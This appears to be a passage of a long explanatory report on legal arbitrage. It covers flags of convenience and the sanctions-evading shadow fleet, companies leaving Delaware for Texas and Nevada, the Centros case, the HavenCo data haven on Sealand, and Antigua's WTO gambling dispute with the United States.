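| Cameroon | 138 | 44 | 31.9% | Black |

The five largest open registries together had a rate of 4.1%, against about 4.0% for all ships. The Bahamas and Malta are level with Greece, while Panama is clearly worse. Norway and Denmark do much better than any of them. Some smaller open registries, such as Palau and the Comoros, are as bad as the critics say.

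Ship type and the choice of which ships to inspect also contribute to these differences. Inspectors detained general cargo ships in 6.8% of inspections in 2025 and container ships in 2.0%, so a register with many small, old cargo ships will look bad even if it supervises them as well as any other register. Inspectors also pick out ships they expect to be in poor condition. The figures are still good enough to reject the claim that open registries as such have dangerous ships.

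The union federation's case depends less on the condition of ships, and its first complaint is about pay. The Maritime Labour Convention sets no binding wage, and the International Labour Organization's recommended minimum for an able seafarer is only about $690 a month in 2026. The American cost figures support this complaint, though recruiting abroad also gives work to Filipino and Indian seafarers whom a national crewing rule would exclude.

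An owner who runs out of money may abandon the crew, no longer paying or supplying them, and they often cannot leave without losing their claim to wages. The International Transport Workers' Federation counted more than 6,000 abandoned seafarers on about 400 ships in 2025, roughly twice as many people as in 2024. It said that about four fifths of the ships flew flags on its list of flags of convenience. That list includes the five big registries as well as the worst small ones, so the total does not show which registries are responsible. In *Legal Committee (LEG 113)*, his closing speech to an IMO committee, Secretary-General Dominguez (2026) called seafarers' well-being a continuing and great concern.

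The federation also complains that nobody is accountable. If the owner is a company with one ship, and the flag state has no officials nearby and little interest in the crew, an unpaid sailor often has to ask the port state, a union or a charity for help. Port inspections do not measure this, so a ship can pass every one and still leave its crew with no one to sue if the owner disappears.

### The shadow fleet

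These pressures work on ships that want to trade with strict ports and buy mainstream insurance. Since 2022 many tankers have largely given up both. In December of that year the G7 countries and the European Union barred their shipping firms and insurers from handling Russian crude sold above a capped price, at first $60 a barrel. Traders who wanted to sell above the cap assembled fleets of old tankers with obscure owners and other insurers. Tankers carrying Iranian and Venezuelan oil already operated this way. Together these tankers are usually called the shadow fleet.

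The United States, Britain and the EU then imposed sanctions on individual ships and pressed flag states to remove them from their registries. When Panama and other large registries did so, many owners moved to smaller ones. When those also removed the ships, some owners falsely claimed a flag, using forged certificates or papers bought from fake registries, which sell certificates in the name of a state that has not authorised them.

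TradeWinds put the number of ships under false flags at more than 100 in about 2023. By 2026 the IMO had identified 529, of which 356 had no classification society, according to Marine Insight's *IMO Identifies 529 False-Flagged Ships Ahead Of Key Legal Sub-Committee Meeting*. Riviera's *New guidelines on ship registration aim to cut fraudulent registration* reports that the maritime data firm Windward counted more than 2,100 ships in the shadow fleet in the first quarter of 2026. Windward also found 20 fraudulent registries and 290 tankers broadcasting fraudulent flags, 88% of them linked to Western sanctions.

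European port inspectors rarely see these tankers. The Paris MoU warns that such ships pass its members' coasts without calling at their ports. Many load in Russia, which the other members suspended from the agreement in May 2022, and unload in Asia. The threat of exclusion that deters ordinary owners from breaking the rules has little effect on ships that sanctions already exclude. When a large registry removes such a ship, the ship keeps sailing with worse supervision or none.

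### Ships without a nationality

A false flag gives a ship much less legal protection than a weak one. The Saiga judgment stops other states from second-guessing a registration that a state has granted. If no state has granted one, the ship has no nationality. Under Article 110, a warship may board a foreign merchant ship on the high seas if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the ship is stateless. If the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, the boarding state must pay compensation.

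Navies and coast guards have begun to use this power. In December 2025 American forces seized the tanker Skipper off Venezuela. It was flying the flag of Guyana, whose government said it had never registered the ship. The Bella 1, the tanker that outran a Coast Guard cutter that same month, had also falsely claimed to be Guyanese. During the chase its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull, and Russia registered it as the Marinera. The United States still treated it as stateless and seized it in the North Atlantic in January 2026, over Russian protests. Article 92 generally bans changing flags during a voyage, which weakened Russia's position, though Russia could answer that a ship with no nationality has no flag to change.

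European governments have been more cautious. In April 2025 Estonia detained the tanker Kiwala, whose claim to a Djibouti flag was false, and later let it go. By September the ship was called the Boracay and claimed the flag of Benin. French forces boarded it off Brittany that month and arrested two officers, but it sailed on a few days later.

States disagree about what they may do after such a boarding. Article 110 only provides for a visit to check the ship's right to its flag. American courts hold that a stateless ship is open to any state's jurisdiction, so the United States can seize it and prosecute the crew. Other lawyers think the boarding state needs a further basis, such as a treaty or a link between the offence and its territory. On that view, a navy could establish that a tanker is stateless and still have to let it go. Trying to stop a tanker also risks escalation. When Estonia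 tried to stop the Jaguar in May 2025, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace.

A genuine flag, even from a small registry, still offers substantial protection. Finnish police boarded the Eagle S, a tanker registered in the Cook Islands, after an anchor damaged an undersea power cable in December 2024. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against the ship's officers because the damage had occurred outside Finland's territorial sea. The court found that jurisdiction lay with the flag state or the officers' home countries.

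IMO has tried to make false registration harder. It already requires ships to carry a continuous record of their flags, owners and classification societies. In March 2025 its legal committee decided to write guidelines on registration and planned to finish them in 2027, according to IMO's *Legal Committee work on fraudulent registration of ships*. The committee approved them a year early, in April 2026. The guidelines are meant to help registries check owners and detect forged documents, according to Bureau Veritas, a classification society. They are voluntary, so they can help an honest registry that lacks expertise but cannot stop a fraudulent one. No binding international framework governs registration, according to Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags*. Britain has proposed reviving the 1986 convention on ship registration, which it calls "homeless"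 within the UN system.

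## How companies choose Delaware law, and why some now leave

Choosing a company's law takes even less effort than choosing a ship's flag. American states accept one another's companies without requiring any link between a company and the state where it was formed, so there is no equivalent of the shipping dispute over the "genuine link". Delaware has about a million residents and more than two million registered companies and other business entities. These include about two thirds of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue, though only one of those has its headquarters there.

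### The internal affairs doctrine

Companies can choose Delaware law because of the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the place of incorporation governs relations among a company's directors, officers and shareholders. That law determines who votes on a merger, what directors owe shareholders and when a shareholder may sue. According to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, courts first stated the rule in the 1860s, when it seldom mattered because most companies operated in a single state. Judges kept it as business spread across state lines, largely because a company could not obey several states' rules on the same vote.

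The rule determined the outcome of a merger dispute in 2005. Examen, a Delaware company that sold software for managing legal bills, had agreed to merge with a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier. The investment firm VantagePoint, which wanted to stop the deal, held 83% of Examen's preferred shares but only about 13.5% of all the votes. Under Delaware law all shareholders voted together, so VantagePoint would lose. California law gave preferred shareholders a separate vote, with which VantagePoint could have blocked the merger. A California statute, section 2115, applied that law to outside companies that did more than half their business in the state and had more than half their voting shares held by people with California addresses.

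In *Vantagepoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* (2005), Justice Holland of the Delaware Supreme Court held that Delaware law governed the vote. He reasoned that a company might meet California's tests one year and fail them the next, and that its directors and shareholders need to know which rules bind them. He added that the US Constitution required this result in all but the rarest cases. The US Supreme Court has never gone that far. Section 2115 also exempts companies listed on the main stock exchanges, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher, so it never affected the largest ones.

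Courts apply the doctrine to foreign companies too. In *McDermott Inc. v. Lewis* (1987), the Delaware Supreme Court applied Panama's law to the internal affairs of a company incorporated there. New York's highest court similarly applied English law to Barclays in *Ezrasons, Inc. v. Rudd* (2025). A shareholder had sued the British bank's directors on the bank's behalf, but English law reserves such suits for people listed on the company's register of members, and this shareholder was not listed. Judge Cannataro upheld the dismissal of the case, treating the doctrine as judge-made law that New York's legislature could override if it did so clearly.

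### What incorporation leaves unchanged

A company chartered in Delaware that runs a factory in Ohio must still follow Ohio's rules on wages, pollution and property tax. Employment and environmental law generally apply where the work happens, and a state can tax business within its borders even if the company is chartered elsewhere. Federal securities law applies to companies that sell shares to the American public. *Dormancy and Delaware* describes corporate regulation as divided among the federal government, the states where a company operates and the state that chartered it.

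The boundary of a company's internal affairs is sometimes hard to draw. Alexander Lidow, the former head of the chipmaker International Rectifier, claimed that the company had forced him out for raising concerns about its conduct. Appointing and dismissing officers is normally an internal matter, but the California Court of Appeal (2012) applied California law because he claimed that an out-of-state company had retaliated against an officer for complaining of possibly harmful or unethical activity.

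Reincorporating saves a company much less than reflagging saves a shipowner, who can replace a national crew with a cheaper one. Moving to or from Delaware leaves a company's wage bill the same and mainly changes its yearly fee and how easily shareholders can sue the people who run it.

States might come to regulate more of the governance of companies chartered elsewhere. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs affected. *Dormancy and Delaware* argues that this tolerance of out-of-state effects could encourage more laws like California's section 2115. The pork case did not concern shareholders, so this remains a prediction.

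### How New Jersey lost the business

In the early nineteenth century, American legislatures often granted charters one at a time and limited what each company could do. Legislatures later loosened these limits, and New Jersey went furthest. Its laws of 1888 and 1889 let companies own shares in other companies, which was useful because courts had begun to attack the trusts through which groups such as Standard Oil controlled nominally separate firms. The state revised its company law more broadly in 1896. Large companies moved to New Jersey, and their fees and taxes came to fund much of the state's budget. In 1899 Standard Oil made its New Jersey company the parent of the whole group.

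That same year Delaware passed a similar law with lower charges. Delaware remained a minor competitor until 1913. Woodrow Wilson, who was about to go from governor of New Jersey to president, then signed seven antitrust laws known as the Seven Sisters. They sharply restricted the holding companies that had made New Jersey attractive, and new companies turned to Delaware. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions within a few years, but the business did not return.

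By then lawyers had learned Delaware's law, and each new ruling there made the next one easier to predict. Delaware is also small and came to depend on companies' fees, which gave it an unusual reason to keep them content. The legal scholar Roberta Romano argued in the 1980s that this dependence reassures companies, since a state that would lose so much money is unlikely to turn against them. A large state could turn against them with little effect on its budget.

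### What Delaware sells and what it charges

Delaware's best-known attraction is the Court of Chancery, where specialist judges decide company disputes without a jury and explain their reasons in writing. The court also works quickly. Examen, whose merger agreement was due to expire on 15 April 2005, sued on 3 March and had its ruling on 29 March. VantagePoint appealed on 1 April, the Delaware Supreme Court refused to delay the merger on 5 April, and the companies merged that day. In a slower court, the agreement could have expired before the judges ruled.

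The court's past decisions are also valuable, because a director who wants to know whether a planned sale is safe can usually find a Delaware case about a similar one, and lawyers throughout the country know where to look. The legislature also updates the company statute often, on the advice of a council of practising corporate lawyers. Critics see that council as evidence that the industry writes its own rules.

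In return, a Delaware corporation pays a yearly franchise tax that does not depend on its profits. It can calculate the tax in two ways and pay the lower amount. Take a start-up with assets of $500,000 whose charter lets it issue 10 million shares of negligible face value, of which it has issued 8 million. One method charges $250 for the first 10,000 authorised shares and $85 for every further 10,000:

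250 + 85 × 999 = $85,165.

The other method divides the assets by the issued shares, which gives $0.0625 a share, and multiplies that by the 10 million authorised shares to reach $625,000. The state charges $400 for each million dollars or part of a million, so the start-up owes $400 plus a small filing fee.

Delaware's annual franchise tax is capped at $200,000 for most corporations, while large listed companies pay $250,000. Dell was worth $258 billion when it left Delaware in June 2026, so a $250,000 tax came to about $1 a year for each million dollars of its market value. The tax is the greatest burden for smaller listed companies that have authorised many shares. *The race for corporate America* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Sonoma Pharmaceuticals was paying $200,000 a year in Delaware and expected to pay $650 in Nevada.

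The local news site Spotlight Delaware reports that the state had more than 2.28 million legal entities at the end of 2025, about 130,000 more than a year earlier. They were expected to bring in more than $2.1 billion, which the site describes as about a third of state revenue. The $2.1 billion is 29% of the $7.3 billion limit on appropriations in the next budget. This income helps Delaware do without a sales tax.

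### How a company changes state

When a listed Delaware company wants to become a Texas one, its board adopts a plan of conversion, which sets out the new charter and usually exchanges each old share for one new share. The company then sends shareholders a proxy statement that compares the two states' laws and explains why the board wants to move.

Until 2022 Delaware required every shareholder to consent to a conversion. It now requires approval from a majority of the outstanding voting shares, unless the charter sets a higher bar, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Archer Aviation's proposal to move to Texas failed in June 2026 with 30.82% in favour, according to *DExit Trends*, a running count by the economic consultancy Analysis Group. If a few holders have enough votes, they can approve the move in writing without a meeting. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, left this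 way.

The company next files a certificate of conversion in Delaware and matching papers in Texas, and pays any franchise tax it owes. No Delaware official has to approve the exit. The company announces the change to investors in a Form 8-K, the filing that listed companies use for major events. It is still the same legal person, so it keeps its property, debts, contracts and pending lawsuits, though a loan agreement may require the lender's consent to the move.

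### The Musk pay case

In 2018 Tesla, then a Delaware company, agreed that Elon Musk could earn twelve sets of stock options if Tesla met a series of targets. Each set would let him buy shares equal to 1% of Tesla's total that January. A shareholder who owned nine shares, according to the Cape Gazette's *Delaware Supreme Court reverses Chancery Court's Tesla decision* (2025), sued in June 2018. By January 2023 Tesla had met every target.

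The case depended on how closely a court should examine the deal. Under the business judgment rule, judges leave a decision alone if the directors were properly informed and had no personal stake in it. If a controlling shareholder is on both sides of a deal, judges may instead ask whether it was entirely fair and require the defendants to prove that both the process and the price were fair. Musk held only 21.9% of Tesla, but on 30 January 2024 Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, decided that he had controlled the negotiation over his pay. She found that Tesla's directors had not proved the plan fair, and she cancelled all of it, about $56 billion in options.

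Musk urged companies never to incorporate in Delaware. On 13 June 2024 Tesla's shareholders approved the pay plan again and voted, with 63% in favour, to reincorporate in Texas. In December McCormick ruled that the new vote on pay had no legal effect and awarded the plaintiff's lawyers $345 million. For directors elsewhere, the case meant that a shareholder with a fifth of the votes might count as a controller, and that a court could undo a pay plan years after shareholders had approved it.

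Delaware's courts did not block companies that wanted to leave. Tripadvisor, the travel website, planned to move to Nevada, where its controlling shareholder would be harder to sue, and investors challenged the plan. The Court of Chancery applied the fairness test, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision on 4 February 2025 in *Maffei v. Palkon*. Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers explain in *Is “DExit” real?* that the justices considered protection from hypothetical future lawsuits too speculative to count as a benefit to the controller. A court might rule differently if a company were moving to escape a lawsuit already under way.

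### Delaware changes its statute

Thirteen days after the Tripadvisor ruling, Delaware legislators introduced Senate Bill 21 (SB 21). It became law 37 days later, on 26 March 2025. The law firm Potter Anderson, which later defended the statute for the state, says supporters stressed the need to keep companies in Delaware and protect the revenue they bring.

SB 21 made it easier to defend a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder. Previously, the defendants could generally avoid a fairness review only if both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders had approved the deal. Either approval is now enough to rule out damages or an injunction, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2026). A deal that buys out the public shareholders still needs both.

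The law also narrowed the definition of a controller. A shareholder without a majority now normally needs at least a third of the votes as well as practical power over the company. Musk's 21.9% of Tesla would not have been enough. SB 21 also limited which internal records shareholders can demand, though they often need those records to show that anything was wrong. The law also applied to past deals, except those that shareholders had challenged in court by 17 February, the day legislators introduced it.

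### Texas and Nevada make their offers

Texas opened a specialised Business Court on 1 September 2024. According to Hoggatt and colleagues, it received 192 cases in its first year and issued 42 written opinions. With so few opinions, a lawyer will often find no Texas ruling on a question that Delaware judges settled decades ago.

In May 2025 Texas adopted Senate Bill 29, which writes the business judgment rule into statute. It also lets a listed company require shareholders to own a minimum stake, set at up to 3% of its shares, before they can sue directors on its behalf. Tesla adopted the 3% threshold almost immediately. When Tesla moved to Texas it was worth $581.9 billion, so a 3% stake would have been worth about $17.5 billion. Very few investors own that much, and the owner of nine shares who brought the pay case could not have done so under this rule. The law also excludes most e-mails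 and text messages from the records that shareholders can demand, and a companion statute, Senate Bill 1057, lets companies restrict who may put proposals to a shareholder vote.

Nevada's Assembly Bill 239, also from May 2025, strengthened the protection for managers that the state had long advertised. Directors and officers are liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Even a deal with a controlling shareholder is presumed fair if disinterested directors approve it. Nevada's weakness is its courts, where elected judges hear business cases. A permanent court with appointed judges would need further approval from legislators and then voters.

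Texas and Nevada want different things from the companies they attract. David Berger, a lawyer at Wilson Sonsini who advises corporate boards, told Anderson that Texas wants companies to bring some of their operations as well as their incorporation. The state cares less about incorporation fees, and many of the large companies that chose its law were already based there. Nevada appeals both to smaller firms that mind Delaware's tax and to technology companies with powerful founders. In July 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced its move to Nevada and urged the companies it invests in to consider following.

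### Two rulings from Delaware's Supreme Court

On 19 December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 pay plan. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the justices ruled only on the remedy. They held that cancelling the whole plan left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and that the plaintiff had not met his burden of showing that another remedy would be proper. The court awarded the plaintiff $1 and cut his lawyers' fee to four times the value of their hours, a total that Tesla's brief had put at $54 million.

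The justices did not decide whether McCormick was right to treat Musk as a controller or the plan as unfair. They had "varying views" on liability, according to a passage quoted by the law firm Morris James (2026). SB 21 settled the question of control for later cases, provided that the statute survived.

The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 on 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. A shareholder of Clearway, an energy company, claimed that it had paid its majority owner too much for an interest in an Idaho wind project. He argued that SB 21 unconstitutionally took away the Court of Chancery's power to grant relief and wiped out claims that shareholders already had. The justices reasoned that the Court of Chancery could still hear such cases, and that legislators may change the standard it applies and the relief it can give. They also found that the shareholder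 had no property right in the law staying as it was. SB 21 moved Delaware some way towards its competitors' rules, and whether shareholders gain or lose from such changes has long been debated.

### Who has left

Analysis Group counted 33 companies worth at least $250 million that left Delaware for another state between 1 January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five that moved in. The net loss is 28, though Analysis Group's text gives it as 27. The departures equal about 1% of the 3,579 American companies of that size listed on the two main exchanges. Twelve of the 33 left in the first half of 2026, seven for Texas and five for Nevada. Anderson's broader count, which includes smaller companies and moves from other states, has 29 announced moves to Texas and Nevada that year by mid-2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025.

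The table shows some of the largest moves.

| Company | Date | Move | Value ($ billion) | Largest holder's votes | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2024 | Delaware to Texas | 581.9 | 22% | 63% |
| Roblox | May 2025 | Delaware to Nevada | 59.0 | 61% | 70% |
| Coinbase | December 2025 | Delaware to Texas | 67.5 | 49% | Written consent |
| Datadog | April 2026 | Delaware to Nevada | 45.7 | 17% | 57% |
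| Dell | June 2026 | Delaware to Texas | 258.1 | 78% | 94% or 97% |
| Exxon Mobil | July 2026 | New Jersey to Texas | 564.8 | 9% | 71% |

Exxon Mobil has now left New Jersey too. It is the legal successor of Standard Oil of New Jersey, the best-known company from the state's years of dominance.

Companies with a dominant shareholder can leave most easily, and their founders have the most to gain from weaker shareholder suits. In six of the twelve departures of early 2026, one holder had more than a third of the votes. The other six companies had to persuade a wider group, and support ranged from 50% to 63%. That is low for a board proposal, which suggests that many institutional investors are unconvinced.

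The departures cost Delaware little money directly. Even if all 33 companies had paid the top rate, the state would lose $8.25 million a year, about 0.4% of what it earns from its registered entities. Growth in the number of corporations was expected to add $13.6 million. But Rick Geisenberger, a former state finance secretary, called it "totally unprecedented" that franchise revenue had stayed nearly flat for two years while share prices rose strongly.

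New listings are a better early sign, because a company that goes public under Texas law may never become a Delaware one. By one count, Delaware's share of companies listing on the stock market fell to 61.8% in 2025, from a historical average near 87%. Analysis Group, which excludes foreign-incorporated companies and those worth less than $250 million, puts the 2025 share at 77%. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, said that most newly listed companies that avoided Delaware had incorporated abroad, particularly in the Caribbean, so Texas and Nevada account for only part of the fall. By Analysis Group's measure, Delaware's share recovered to 87% in the first half of 2026, but weighted by market value it was only 7%, because Musk's rocket company SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion, listed as a Texas company.

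### Centros and the British companies of Europe

Many European countries traditionally did not let founders choose which country's law would govern their company. Open Casebook's *Choice of Law* notes that countries outside the United States often apply their own company law to any firm with its headquarters, or some other substantial connection, on their territory. A German court could refuse to treat a company as validly formed if its founders had registered it in England but ran it from Germany.

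The Centros case changed this within the European Union. A Danish couple, the Brydes, registered Centros Ltd in England in 1992, though they meant to do business only in Denmark. Danish law required a new private company to have 200,000 kroner of capital, while English law required almost none. When they applied to register a Danish branch, the authorities refused because the couple were avoiding the capital rule. In March 1999 the European Court of Justice held that the refusal breached the freedom to set up business in other member states. The court said that choosing the country with the least restrictive company law was not in itself an abuse, though Denmark could still act against fraud.

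Further judgments in 2002 and 2003 made it harder for member states to deny such companies recognition or impose extra conditions on them. Small firms responded quickly, especially in Germany, where a private company needed €25,000 in capital. The economists Marco Becht, Colin Mayer and Hannes Wagner found that more than 60,000 private companies from other EU countries registered in Britain between 2003 and 2006, and that minimum capital rules and set-up costs largely explained the choice. Most were tiny and, unlike the companies leaving Delaware, had few outside shareholders. Their founders mainly wanted limited liability at a low price.

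In 2008 Germany created a form of private company that founders can start with €1, and registering in Britain lost much of its appeal. Then Britain left the European Union, and from January 2021 its companies could no longer rely on the Centros ruling. German courts went back to applying German law to British companies run from Germany, and a Munich court ruled that year that an English limited company based in Germany no longer had its own legal personality under German law. An owner who had kept an English company could now be personally liable for its debts, even though British law had not changed.

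## Offshore hosting and the data haven at Sealand

A British company run from Munich moved only its legal seat. Operators who use offshore hosting move their servers instead, hoping that a court in their home country cannot reach data stored abroad. A data haven is a place that offers them good computers and network links under permissive law.

The term "data haven" began as a warning in the 1970s, according to *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann 2012). Governments were passing privacy laws for databases on their territory, and some companies shipped their computers and tapes to countries with looser rules. A German association of detective agencies decided to move its files to Luxembourg. Officials worried that small countries would compete for this business as tax havens did. By the 1990s, some programmers who called themselves cypherpunks thought data havens were worth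 building. They wanted encryption to put speech and payments beyond any government's control.

### From Anguilla to the North Sea

Two of them, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, met in 1998 at a conference on financial cryptography in Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean. Hastings had moved there to work on online gambling and had set up a data haven company of his own. They agreed that Anguilla was unsuitable because gambling and pornography were illegal there and a court order could shut a company down. Hastings had also lost patience with local corruption. They considered Pacific islands and building new land on an underwater bank about a hundred miles off San Diego before settling on Sealand.

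Sealand is a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the English coast. It measures 120 feet by 50 and stands on two hollow concrete legs, 60 feet above the sea. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it a principality, with himself as prince. In 1968 an English judge acquitted him of firearms offences because the platform lay outside British waters, which then extended three miles. Ten years later a German lawyer seized the platform, and Bates took it back by helicopter. Sealand issued stamps, coins and passports, but it seldom had more than four residents.

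The company, HavenCo, launched in 2000 with a cover story in the technology magazine Wired. Its founders thought revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year and hoped to list the company on the stock market at $500 million. The Bates family was to share a third of the initial equity with the company's advisers.

### What HavenCo promised and what it built

HavenCo's rules banned spam, hacking and child pornography, and allowed nearly everything else. The founders expected a typical customer to be a company that wanted to keep its records out of reach of court orders to hand over evidence. They said they would fill the server rooms with nitrogen, so that nobody could enter without breathing equipment, and keep four heavily armed guards on duty. Because Britain could cut a cable, they planned links to several countries, with a satellite connection in reserve. If someone attacked,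 the staff would switch off the machines, perhaps destroy them, and refund the customers. The founders were more cautious with investors, telling them that in the worst case HavenCo would accept British law and operate as a British data centre.

In 2003 Lackey, who had left HavenCo, told the hackers' conference Defcon what the company had actually built. The nitrogen was a myth, and the leg that supposedly held the servers had never been full of them. The company had kept visitors out because there was nothing to see. The fibre-optic cable to England was late, and then the firm providing service over it went bankrupt in the dot-com crash, which cut HavenCo off for two months. The replacement satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

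HavenCo had about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Lackey estimated that it charged ten times as much as a comparable data centre on land. The company covered its day-to-day costs but not its debts, which included large sums it had promised Sealand when everyone expected quick profits.

Michael Bates, Roy's son, who ruled as prince regent, did not insist on those payments until the autumn of 2001. According to Lackey, an adviser to the family then began to intervene in the business and worried that HavenCo was harming Sealand's hopes of recognition. In May 2002 a Malaysian entrepreneur, Alex Tan, proposed to stream films from legally bought DVDs, with one viewer at a time for each film. The film industry had already closed his previous site. Sealand had signed no copyright treaty and could have written a law to permit the service, but the family refused because it feared that the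 United States would put pressure on Britain, and Britain on Sealand. Lackey complained that HavenCo now had more restrictions than an American internet provider.

In November 2002 he agreed to let Sealand take over the company. The family was to restructure the debts and issue shares, and he gave it control of the servers. By his account, the family broke the agreement within days, shut him out, kept his personal computers and never repaid the $220,000 it owed him. He called the company "effectively nationalized". Michael Bates disputes this account and says he too put a great deal into HavenCo and got almost nothing back. The story became public in 2003. The new managers later banned copyright infringement and libel, and the website went offline in 2008.

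### Grimmelmann's argument

Scholars of internet law had usually told HavenCo's story as a contest between the internet and national governments, which the governments won. Grimmelmann thinks this account is incomplete, because HavenCo relied on law as much as it tried to escape it. It wanted protection from its customers' governments, from Britain and from the Bates family, and it needed a different body of law for each.

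Governments could act against HavenCo's customers without reaching the platform. A court in any country where a firm does business can order it to produce whatever it controls, and can jail executives who refuse. Such an order could cover the e-mails of a hypothetical firm described in Wired, which stored them on Sealand and truthfully told investigators that it had none on the premises. To be safe, the firm would have had to move offshore with its data, and Sealand had no room for it. Firms that wanted to sell to the public also needed banks. HavenCo's gambling clients found that they had to incorporate in a country to take payments there, and once they had, they typically rented servers there too.

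Demand was no better among people with less to lose. Professional criminals could rent an ordinary server with a stolen credit card, and people who copied music illegally used free file-sharing programs. Publishers of controversial material that was legal somewhere needed only cheap hosting in a tolerant country. The Tibetan government in exile, the only client that HavenCo publicly confirmed, later moved its site to a company in Arkansas.

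Protection from Britain depended on Sealand being a state. Supporters cited the 1968 acquittal, but the judge had decided only that Parliament had not extended the Firearms Act to the platform, and he did not doubt that it could. The Administrative Court of Cologne considered statehood directly in 1978, when it refused to let a German who had become a citizen of Sealand give up his German nationality. It held that Sealand lacked the territory, population and government that a state needs, according to *Sealand and HavenCo Part IV*, Grimmelmann's post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

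Grimmelmann finds the court's reasoning on territory weak, since people can live on concrete as well as on soil. He thinks Sealand's case on the other two points proves too much, because it would let one person be a state. In any case, Britain extended its territorial waters to twelve miles in 1987, which put the platform inside them, and no state recognises Sealand. Britain has left the family alone because removing them would require force and they threaten none of its important interests. It would probably have stopped tolerating them if HavenCo had become the haven its founders advertised. Sealand's head of security counted on Britain to keep foreign powers and terrorists away.

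HavenCo's only legal protection against the Bates family was the law of Sealand, whose constitution gives the prince the final say over legislation, government and the courts. The founders had considered this risk in their business plan but called a breach of contract "unlikely", because they would control the platform once they occupied it. After the takeover, Lackey had nowhere to sue. A foreign court could have helped him only by claiming authority over events on Sealand, and HavenCo's main selling point was that no foreign court had that authority.

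A host that can ignore other states' law can thus ignore its promises to its guests too. An ordinary government is held to its word by independent judges, a press, voters and a reputation it can lose, but Sealand had too few people to supply any of these. Grimmelmann contrasts it with Iceland, which was strengthening its protection for journalists and had a police force, a public that supported the law and a parliament founded in 930. But the safest hosts will generally have the most to lose from offending other states. A country like Iceland has treaties and trading partners, so it is unlikely to shelter everything that HavenCo meant to.

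HavenCo is weaker evidence for some of these steps than for others. No government ever tried to shut it down, so we cannot know from its history how well a platform at sea would have withstood an attempt. It charged ten times the going rate through the dot-com crash, and might well have failed on recognised soil too. Most of what we know about the takeover comes from Lackey, who lost money in it, and one could read the family's caution more kindly, as that of a would-be state that took other states' laws seriously. The point about the guest's position still holds, because HavenCo would have had no court to turn to whichever account of the quarrel is right. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V*, Grimmelmann limits his verdict to data havens that, like HavenCo, relied on "the smallest nation possible".

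### Antigua's case against the United States

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country, was a better host for online gambling companies than Sealand because other governments recognise it as a state. Wohl (2009), in *The Antigua-United States Online Gambling Dispute*, reports that in 2001 the country had about 70,000 people and 93 licensed gambling organisations, which employed 1,900. One online casino cost $1.5 million to develop and employed 17 people, while an American resort casino could cost $300 million to build. Most of the customers were abroad. An investment bank estimated that Americans supplied 60% of the world's online gambling revenue in 2003.

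An Antiguan licence gave no protection in an American court. In 1998 federal prosecutors charged 21 Americans connected with offshore betting sites under the Wire Act, a 1961 law against taking certain bets by telephone or similar means. Some of them stayed abroad as fugitives. Jay Cohen, a former stock trader who ran the World Sports Exchange from Antigua, went home to contest the charge. He lost in 2000 and received a 21-month prison sentence.

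His case came to the attention of Mark Mendel, a Texas lawyer who thought the United States was breaking its own trade commitments. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, the United States had opened "other recreational services (except sporting)" to foreign suppliers. Antigua hired Mendel and brought a complaint in March 2003. American officials answered that they had never meant to include gambling. The WTO panel had some sympathy with this, but held that a commitment depends on its wording, not on what one party intended.

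The WTO's Appellate Body largely agreed in April 2005. It also accepted that the federal laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order, according to the US Trade Representative's record of the dispute, *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. The United States lost because it had not shown that it applied those laws equally to foreign companies. American companies could take online bets on horse races, but Antiguan companies could not.

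The United States did not change its laws by the April 2006 deadline, and a second panel found against it in March 2007. That May it began to withdraw the commitment itself, becoming the first WTO member to respond to a ruling this way. A member that withdraws a commitment must compensate the members affected, so the United States promised Australia, Canada, the European Union and Japan continued access to markets such as warehousing and technical testing.

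Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, while the United States put Antigua's loss at $500,000. The arbitrators started from two estimates of Antigua's lost annual revenue, $304 million and $196 million. They cut these to $164 million and $128 million because Antigua had also been losing business to rival hosts in the region. Then they counted only horse racing, about 11% of all gambling, which left $18 million and $14 million. Allowing for growth in American demand raised the figures to $23 million and $18 million, and the arbitrators rounded the average up to $21 million. The American Society of International Law's *The WTO Gambling Dispute* reports a rare dissent among the arbitrators over how to measure the loss.

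The arbitrators' award let Antigua suspend its own trade obligations towards the United States, up to $21 million a year. A small country that shuts out American services mostly hurts itself, so they let Antigua suspend American copyrights, patents and trademarks instead. Antigua needed new legislation to do this and had not introduced any by 2009. *WTO Antigua to retaliate against US by suspending IP rights protection* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2013) reported that Antigua announced in January 2013 that it would go ahead. USTR still lists the dispute as pending. *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* (Wilkinson, August 2026) reported that the United States was refusing to pay. Since the award requires no payment, any money would have to come from a settlement.

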